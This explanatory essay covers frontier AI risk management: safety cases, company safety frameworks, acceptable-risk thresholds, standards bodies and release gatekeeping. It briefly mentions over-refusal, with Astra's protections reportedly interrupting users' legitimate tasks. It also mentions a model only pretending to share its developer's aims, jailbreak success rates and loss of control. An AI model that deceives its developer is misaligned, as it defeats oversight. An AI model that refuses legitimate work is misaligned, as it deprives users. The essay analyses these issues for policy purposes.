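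A safety case doesn't remove uncertainty. If the main claim depends on 20 smaller, independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer can be only about 82% sure that they are all true. Touzet and colleagues also point out that people writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support their claim, not for every way the system could cause harm. They may replace a claim they cannot test with a similar one that they can. The paper recommends using risk models as evidence in safety cases, and cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's suggestion that people writing a safety case should try to show that the system is unsafe.

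Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticise the way AI developers and researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the product is retired. In AI, it tends to be an argument about a finished model, made just before release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its final tests.

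They also object to one published template for cyber risk because it uses test results as direct support for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without arguing why those results are sufficient. The danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document is a formality that confirms a decision someone has already made.

Their own example starts from the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events, the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction and the model only pretending to share its developer's aims. For each event, the developer must provide evidence from development, release and use. For the first, the developer might show that it removed dangerous material from the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitors the model after release.

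The criticism is fair, because Boeing's most important mistake on the 737 MAX was an assumption it made early in development, which a safety case that began with the finished aircraft might not have revealed. But evidence from early development will probably prove less for AI than for aircraft. Engineers know why a second channel makes an elevator safer, whereas AI developers often have to test the finished model to find out what a change in training did. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data and that further training is imperfect, so someone still has to take responsibility for the residual risk.

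### How developers' own policies score

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" act. The paper was published in December 2025, and these figures are from a revised version.

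| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For governance, that score is nearly four times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that already exist. The score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, perhaps because nobody has developed good enough methods yet.

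No company scored more than 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios, and xAI's included five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the twelve companies gave a probability and severity for its scenarios, so an outsider could not repeat even the simple ransomware calculation for any of them.

Stelling and colleagues have a stake in the result. They all did the work at SaferAI, and three of them helped write the Campos framework, which supplied the criteria. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The paper discloses the work for G42 and publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. But a company may score low partly because it chose a different approach from SaferAI's. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies'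 research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind the same score, 20%, but gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues.

The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had scored. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to make them vaguer, so a company's score could fall even as its safety work improves.

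## Deciding how much AI risk is acceptable

If a model is estimated to add $50 million a year to ransomware losses, someone has to compare that figure with a criterion for acceptable risk to decide whether to release it. The FAA sets such criteria for aircraft systems, while AI developers mostly set their own.

### Five kinds of criterion

The most direct criterion is a fixed numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A limit in deaths or dollars stops a company from adjusting its criterion to fit the result, lets it hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard, and leaves it free to find better safeguards. Nuclear regulators already use numerical limits. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), American operators must show that a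 reactor will suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and the French limit is ten times stricter.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to tell whether a model meets the limit. A hard limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step on the path to a harm such as a biological attack, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate.

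Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. It treats a plant's yearly chance of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a filter would prevent a tenth of the ransomware model's extra harm, or $5 million a year. The developer would have to install it if it cost $2 million a year, and probably if it cost $6 million, but not if it cost $200 million. Supporters like the constant pressure to improve, since a company that has met a fixed limit can stop. Critics call the principle vague and say it makes companies too cautious.

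Medicines regulators weigh benefit against risk, as device makers do for risks they cannot reduce. By the same reasoning, regulators could accept more risk from an AI model that speeds up drug research than from one that writes advertisements. But benefit and risk are hard to measure on one scale. Maritime regulators used company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue misses benefits such as scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

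A developer can also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. The argument is that if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

The fifth kind of criterion, and the one developers use most, is the capability threshold. It defines which capabilities in a model require the developer to add stronger safeguards. Its supporters accept that capability is only a proxy for risk, but developers can test for it before release.

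### Why developers measure capability

Aircraft engineers can use probabilities because parts fail often enough for them to measure failure rates. An AI developer has no comparable data on criminals using its model, but it can already test how well the model can hack.

Koessler and colleagues rank computing power, capability and risk by how close each is to harm. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act does this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Capability is a better indicator. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

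Their proposal is to decide first how much harm is tolerable, work back to the capability that would cause it, and then test for that capability. Suppose the ransomware developer will accept $100 million a year in extra losses:

- Criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, so each percentage point added to their success rate means 20 more successful attacks, or $100 million.
- The model therefore reaches the limit when it raises the success rate of the whole attack from 2% to 3%.
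- The last two steps of the attack succeed together 10% of the time, so the chance of getting into the network would have to rise from 20% to 30%.

A model reaches the capability threshold when it gives criminals a 30% chance of breaking in, and experts would have to judge which test score corresponds to that. But the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks and the size of the losses are guesses, which together could be wrong by a factor of 6.7. Allowing for that error would lower the threshold to 21.5%, barely above the criminals' success rate without the model. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not as the only basis for setting them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

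Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' thresholds still tend to reflect whether a harm is possible but not how likely it is. This makes it hard to explain why a safeguard is enough. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin in case testers have underestimated the model or users get around its safeguards, but they often leave one out. Capability tests also reveal little about harms such as discrimination.

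None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. Its definition is therefore compatible with accepting a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion loss, which averages $200 million a year, or a 1 in 10 chance, which averages $20 billion.

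### How a moving baseline hides a growing risk

Suppose an AI developer will release any model that adds no more than $60 million a year to ransomware losses. Before the developer's first release, 40 successful attacks a year cost victims a total of $200 million. Each new version raises annual losses by $50 million compared with the one before.

| Release | Total losses a year | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
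|---|---|---|---|
| First | $250 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Second | $300 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Third | $350 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Fourth | $400 million | $50 million | $200 million |

All four versions pass, although losses have doubled. Only the first would have passed if each had been compared with the original baseline. A percentage limit is worse, because the allowance grows with the losses. If each version could add 25%, the total could reach $488 million by the fourth. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

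DePuy's metal hip reached American patients through a similar chain of comparisons, involving 95 earlier devices. Such a chain is harder to control in AI because several companies are releasing models at once. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Two rivals could take turns releasing models, each truthfully saying that it had added little risk beyond what the other's model already posed. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also compared their models with those they expected rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it predicted that the others would.

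European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison, under which a new system may add no risk to the existing state of the art. If each comparison is accurate, risk cannot drift upwards over a series of them. AI developers could instead fix their baseline at a particular date, but they would then have to estimate how much crime there would have been with the tools of, say, 2023, which gets harder every year. Someone would also have to add up the contributions of all the developers, and no single company has the data to do that.

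### Aviation's derivation applied to AI

The British regulators who arrived at one in a billion started from three figures.

| Figure | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | About one per million flight hours | No agreed unit of use, and no record of the worst harms |
| Share to allot | About 10%, for aircraft systems | No basis for dividing a harm between the model, the criminal and the victim's weak defences |
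| Number of failure conditions | Assumed to be 100 | No settled list of uses from which to make a list |

The most serious gap is the lack of an accident rate for AI. Four years without an AI catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that catastrophes happen less than about 0.75 times a year, and that estimate would combine old and new models. The lack of a count of potential catastrophic failure conditions matters less, because the British assumed theirs too.

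A regulator could instead start by choosing the total acceptable risk, but other industries show little agreement on what it should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early attempt to apply such limits to Anthropic's thresholds, used a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year and concluded that the thresholds probably exceeded the highest limit in that range.

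Suppose the regulator set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for all frontier AI and divided it equally among five developers, each with four areas of risk. Each area would have a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year. No developer could prove that it met this limit, but the regulator could still use the figure to set capability thresholds, and then put binding limits on things that testers can measure.

A regulator could limit the success rate of jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give 1% as an example of such a limit and found no company that had set one. Testers could check that a model meets the 1% limit by making about 300 independent attempts, all of which would have to fail, although the result would cover only the kinds of attack they tried. The limit would be arbitrary at first, as aviation's partly was, but the regulator could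 tighten it as incident reports came in.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

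The first of Anthropic's (2026) three main reasons was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Koessler and colleagues had expected capability tests to be much less uncertain than risk estimates, but in biology the difference now looks smaller than they hoped.

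The second reason was that governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. The third was that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues against pausing alone in the new policy, saying that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

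Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

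Many people had taken the promise as firm. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and turned some of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which can conclude that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high while Anthropic continues. Aviation has no equivalent, because an aircraft that misses its limit does not get a certificate.

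The argument against pausing alone depends on what rivals would do. Anthropic cannot know this, and it has a commercial interest in assuming the worst. Even if the company is right about its rivals, the argument supports a rule that binds every developer, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for one.

### OpenAI names a model Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

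On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

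Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and a programme for defenders was due to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the protections may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

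The threshold worked well as a trigger, because OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed it. But a capability threshold cannot show whether the restricted release is safe enough, because limiting access reduces the risk without changing what Astra can do. The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, Astra still failed to refuse 85 requests in every 1,000, and "sufficiently minimized" sets no acceptable failure rate to compare that with. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

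### Who may accept a risk for other people

Passengers accept some risk in exchange for a journey, and patients accept some in exchange for treatment. But risk also falls on people who get nothing in return, such as families who live under a flight path and don't benefit from most of the aircraft overhead, or patients whose hospital is shut down by criminals with the help of an AI model.

In aviation, a public authority accepts risk on passengers' behalf without asking them individually. The limit on that risk is public and applies equally to Airbus and Boeing. The FAA takes comments before it changes the rule, and Congress can overrule the agency. Medical device makers set their own criterion for acceptable risk, which the FDA or a notified body can challenge, but the person who bears the risk of a pacemaker is usually the patient who needs it.

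Frontier AI can also put bystanders at risk, like a family living under a flight path, but its developers have even more freedom than device makers to decide how much risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review. This is a stronger check than leaving the decision to managers alone, but people exposed to the risk, such as hospital patients, have no say in choosing the trustees. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company had committed to seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

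Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it for AI. Developers' claim to understand their models better than any official does is a good reason to involve them in estimating the risk, although governments also hold some of the necessary information, such as intelligence about attackers. It does not give developers the right to accept the risk for other people.

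A national regulator would have that right only for its own public. American nuclear rules consider people within 50 miles of a plant, but a criminal can use an American model to attack a hospital in Kenya. Countries could agree on a minimum level of protection, as they do for aircraft through ICAO. Until then, a regulator could at least set a stricter limit on harm to people who never chose to use the model. American oil and gas facilities already must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

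## Writing safety standards for frontier AI

The manufacturer of an infusion pump can send a hospital a list of the standards the pump meets. The developer in the ransomware example could also name several documents for a bank, but most of them describe how to run the company, and none specifies how to test the model for dangerous abilities or what result would be good enough.

### The documents that exist

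ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a company manages its work on AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets these requirements, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, adds advice on AI to the steps of ISO 31000. Like ISO 31000, it is only guidance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo that shares some authors with the later *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describes the standard's advice on risk criteria. The standard recommends that an organisation decide how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will treat several risks that occur together.

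The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four parts (govern, map, measure and manage), and organisations can use as much of it as they like. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with developers on testing and voluntary guidelines. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, issued a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that spring's alarm over AI hacking.

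Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In November 2024 it described the components of a frontier safety framework, and in April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on subjects such as thresholds, capability tests and safeguards. Members can write these reports quickly because they only have to agree among themselves, but outsiders have no vote and no member has to follow the advice.

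The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to a rulebook for frontier models. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers that sign to write a framework, assess the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards, and report to the European Commission on each model and on serious incidents. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the commitment to decide who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, who oversees it and who provides assurance that it is effective. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report links this arrangement to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The code still leaves each developer to define its own acceptable risk levels, as ISO 14971 does for device makers.

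### Standards for a company and standards for a product

A device company can handle complaints perfectly and still sell a pump that gives people electric shocks. Medical devices therefore have separate standards for running the company, managing the risks of a particular device, and setting the limits the device must meet in tests.

| Subject of the standard | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Frontier models |
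|---|---|---|---|
| Running the company | ISO 13485 | EN 18286, adopted in July 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Managing one product's risks | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228, still a draft | No standard, though the code of practice covers much of this |
| Limits and test methods | IEC 60601-1 and many others | In preparation, for example on accuracy and cybersecurity | None |

Suppose the developer in the ransomware example applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would check that the developer had assessed the risk and that managers had reviewed the estimate of $50 million a year, but isn't responsible for deciding whether $50 million is too much. A product standard would have to specify which kinds of jailbreak testers must try, with what tools and how many times, and how many successes would block the release.

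The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is much closer to ISO 14971 and has nearly the same steps, starting with a description of the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The draft also covers fundamental rights, so the maker of a hiring system would have to treat discrimination as a harm. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels.

A frontier developer would have trouble with the first step because the draft defines misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The definition includes deliberate misuse and interaction with other AI systems, so parts of it would suit a frontier model. But someone would still need to replace "intended purpose" with a description of the model's likely users and abilities. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers could learn about outside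 uses from contracts and monitoring after release, and add that a developer already knows the context when it uses a model internally.

### Developers' frameworks compared with established standards

The Oxford memo compares the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to cover safety in a standard.

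| Step | Established standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management answers for risk, a separate body oversees it, and the work has enough resources | Name an officer or committee, but most are vague about resources |
| Criteria | Take account of likelihood and consequences | Describe dangerous capabilities in words, usually without explaining the choice |
| Identification | Search widely and record gaps in knowledge | Mostly start from a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
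| Analysis | Combine several techniques to estimate likelihood and severity | Rely mainly on model tests, with no clear link from score to risk |
| Evaluation | Compare the risk with the criteria before and after adding controls | Often compare only once, though Microsoft does both |
| Treatment | Justify the controls, check that they work and judge the residual risk | List possible safeguards, but few explain how the company will apply them |

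The gap at the analysis step matters most, because the later steps depend on that analysis. If nobody knows how a score of 60% on a hacking test relates to the number of successful attacks, a threshold of 60% is no more justified than one of 40%.

OpenAI's framework also conflicts with medical device standards in a way that better documentation would not fix. It covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It could therefore exclude a severe risk because that risk is hard to measure, whereas a device maker has to judge such a risk by its severity alone.

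Developers are ahead of the general standards in other respects. Anthropic and Microsoft use a quick assessment to decide when a model needs a deeper one, a step that Guide 51 lacks. Some frameworks provide for incident reports, outside stress tests or staged release, which the general standards rarely mention. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the structure of the standards with the AI-specific methods of the frameworks.

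They could assess only what the companies had published, and they acknowledge that a company may do more internally. Three of them worked at SaferAI, whose risk management framework the memo cites. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, so some entries may be out of date. A standards committee could still use the comparison as a list of questions for any new framework.

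### Europe tries the committee route

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, as in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the rules for these systems. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The two bodies' joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

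| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first of the standards, on quality management, and the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
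| October 2026 | The Commission lists that standard in the Official Journal |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the listing date as 14 October, almost 41 months after the original request. The other requested standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's standards body was taking comments on the draft risk management standard until 11 November.

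The quality management standard belongs in the first row of the earlier table. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Following it gives a company a clearer way to show that its organisation meets the law, but not that its hiring system is accurate enough.

Some of the delay was outside the committee's control. It started work from a proposal, before the EU had settled the final text of the act. The second deadline came 69 days after the new request, while an ISO enquiry ballot takes 84 days. The request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), also ruled out copying ISO and IEC standards unless they were compatible with the act's aims and definitions. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, JTC 21 was one of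 the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, and some requirements had no international precedent.

The committee has also published competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. In September 2025 the standards bodies postponed new projects that were not part of the Commission's request.

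By then the law was close to taking effect without the standards it relied on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late preparation of those standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies, so the missing standards may not fully explain the delay.

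Aviation coped better with a longer delay. While the FAA spent 21 years adopting its system safety rule, manufacturers could work from a draft, and the existing rules still applied. The AI Act had no earlier rules to fall back on. Its postponement also gave companies with employees on standards committees an incentive to stall, because they have seen that a late standard can delay the law. Nothing suggests that members of JTC 21 stalled on purpose, but a future law could remove this incentive by naming a substitute for any standard that misses its deadline.

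None of this work was specifically about frontier models. The European Parliament's briefing notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as before, the first standard would take legal effect in mid-2030.

### Tests that expire before the standard is ready

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch had corrected the set between the two results, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the correction cannot account for most of the rise.

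Suppose a committee had begun work in July 2025 on a standard that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on a hacking test, and that models saturated the test just as quickly. On ISO's normal 36-month schedule, the standard would appear in July 2028, 22 months after the test had stopped being useful, and every frontier model would exceed the threshold. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, so the committee might not correct the problem until 2033.

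The rest of such a standard could last much longer. ISO 14971 kept almost the same process between 2007 and 2019, although the devices it covers changed a great deal. A requirement to estimate risk before release, or to repeat tests when attackers get better tools, does not depend on any particular model's score. Most proposals for faster standards therefore separate the lasting requirements from the test methods, or let a smaller group approve the text.

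### Faster routes and what they give up

A goal-based standard states what the developer must show and leaves the method to a separate document. It might require evidence that a model raises criminals' chance of a successful attack by no more than one percentage point, and refer to a list of accepted hacking tests. The full committee would vote on the goal, and a small group of specialists could replace a test within weeks. The FAA already separates its regulations from its advisory circulars in this way. But an easy test can make a strict goal meaningless, so the specialists would have power that the balance rules are supposed to spread among different interests. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the next section covers, could keep the list.

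Interim specifications require less agreement than full standards, but only for a limited time. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" with a simple majority of the voting countries on a committee, and must replace or withdraw it within six years. If all 30 countries on a committee voted, 16 would be enough, whereas a full standard would need at least 20. The EU has a stronger version called common specifications, which the Commission can write itself if a standard is late or inadequate. National governments vote on the text, but the industry and consumer groups on the standards committee do not. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would use this power to replace deficient AI standards, and whether it had the expertise to judge them. The Commission would need that expertise because it would no longer have a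 committee of engineers to catch its mistakes.

A code of practice can be faster still. Independent experts wrote the EU's code in about ten months, with comments from around a thousand participants. The experts decided what to do with the comments, so they could finish without having to resolve sustained objections. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did. A developer that signs does not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so it still has to satisfy the Commission that it complies with the law.

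CEN and CENELEC kept the committee but removed some of its protections. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let small groups of active experts finish the delayed drafts. They can also publish a standard without a final vote if the public enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version, and calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

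This is a real loss because if a patients' group found during the enquiry that an accuracy test ignored older patients, companies could follow the faulty test until the committee revised it. The law firm CMS reports that supporters saw the procedure as a balance between urgency and transparency, while some drafters warned that it was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

Small drafting groups also make it more important for outsiders to see who wrote what. The Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only with its members, and cited copyright and data protection as reasons for not publishing the minutes. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the minutes would take little of the committee's time, so urgency is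 a poor reason for keeping them private.

### Whether standards are premature

Opponents of early standards argue that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk, and Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests support that argument. A harmonised standard based on inconclusive tests would also make it harder for European authorities to challenge a company's results.

The Hyperdimensional essay gives another reason to wait. Its author, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues that developers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use them, and that nobody could have designed today's cybersecurity practices when software was new. He adds that a government standard issued in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September.

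Yet he was just as critical of reviewing models without a standard. That month President Trump had signed an order setting up an officially voluntary testing programme, but the essay argues that it worked as a licensing system. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model and apparently had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. According to Hyperdimensional, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, so each week of waiting was expensive. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, and OpenAI had a direct interest in the outcome.

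The essay predicted that the government would keep refusing to approve new models until it had a standard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely that September, so the restrictions on new models did not last. But approving a model without a stated criterion is as arbitrary as refusing one, because if officials allow one company's model and block its rival's, neither company can show that the officials applied a different test to each.

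Aviation regulators can review a new technology before a general standard exists. When an aircraft has a new feature that the regulations do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that design. It publishes them, usually invites comments, and then judges the aircraft against them. The conditions may be too strict or too lenient, but the manufacturer knows them before the FAA decides, and the FAA can change them for the next design.

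A government could do the same for a frontier model by stating before the review which tests it will run, how skilled an attacker it will assume and what failure rate would block the release. It might have to give some details only to the developer, because a published list of attacks could help criminals. It would need to claim only that it would apply the tests consistently, not that they were the best possible.

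The argument that standards are premature is therefore strong against a permanent pass mark, but weak against rules for conducting and reporting tests. The ransomware developer's 10,000 refusals, for example, were hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were independent. A committee could already require a developer to disclose that number, how long the testers had, what tools they used and which results it left out. Those requirements would still be useful after every current test was saturated.

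## Choosing who tests AI models and who can stop a release

Once rules for testing frontier models exist, someone has to run the tests, pay for them and decide what happens when a model fails. Aircraft manufacturers do most of their own testing, but they cannot sell an airliner for passenger service until the FAA has certified the design. American AI developers also test their own models, but they normally decide for themselves whether to release them. In 2026 executives, officials and critics argued about whether to change this, with five main arrangements to choose from.

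| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, like the FAA | Congress and the agency | The agency, or outside testers it authorises | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency |
| Industry-funded body under federal oversight, like FINRA | The body, with a federal agency above it | The body, with government laboratories | Mostly developers | Nobody at first, later the body |
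| Industry body without government | The body | Undecided | Presumably developers | Nobody, unless the members agree to obey it |
| Private testers licensed by government | Government sets the goal, testers choose the methods | The licensed firms | Usually the developer | A tester that withholds its certificate, or the government |
| No new gatekeeper | Each developer, within existing law | The developer | The developer | The developer |

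### A government agency with the power to refuse

Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the proposal closest to aviation regulation. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the rules would bind his own company. He would make outside testing compulsory for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft.

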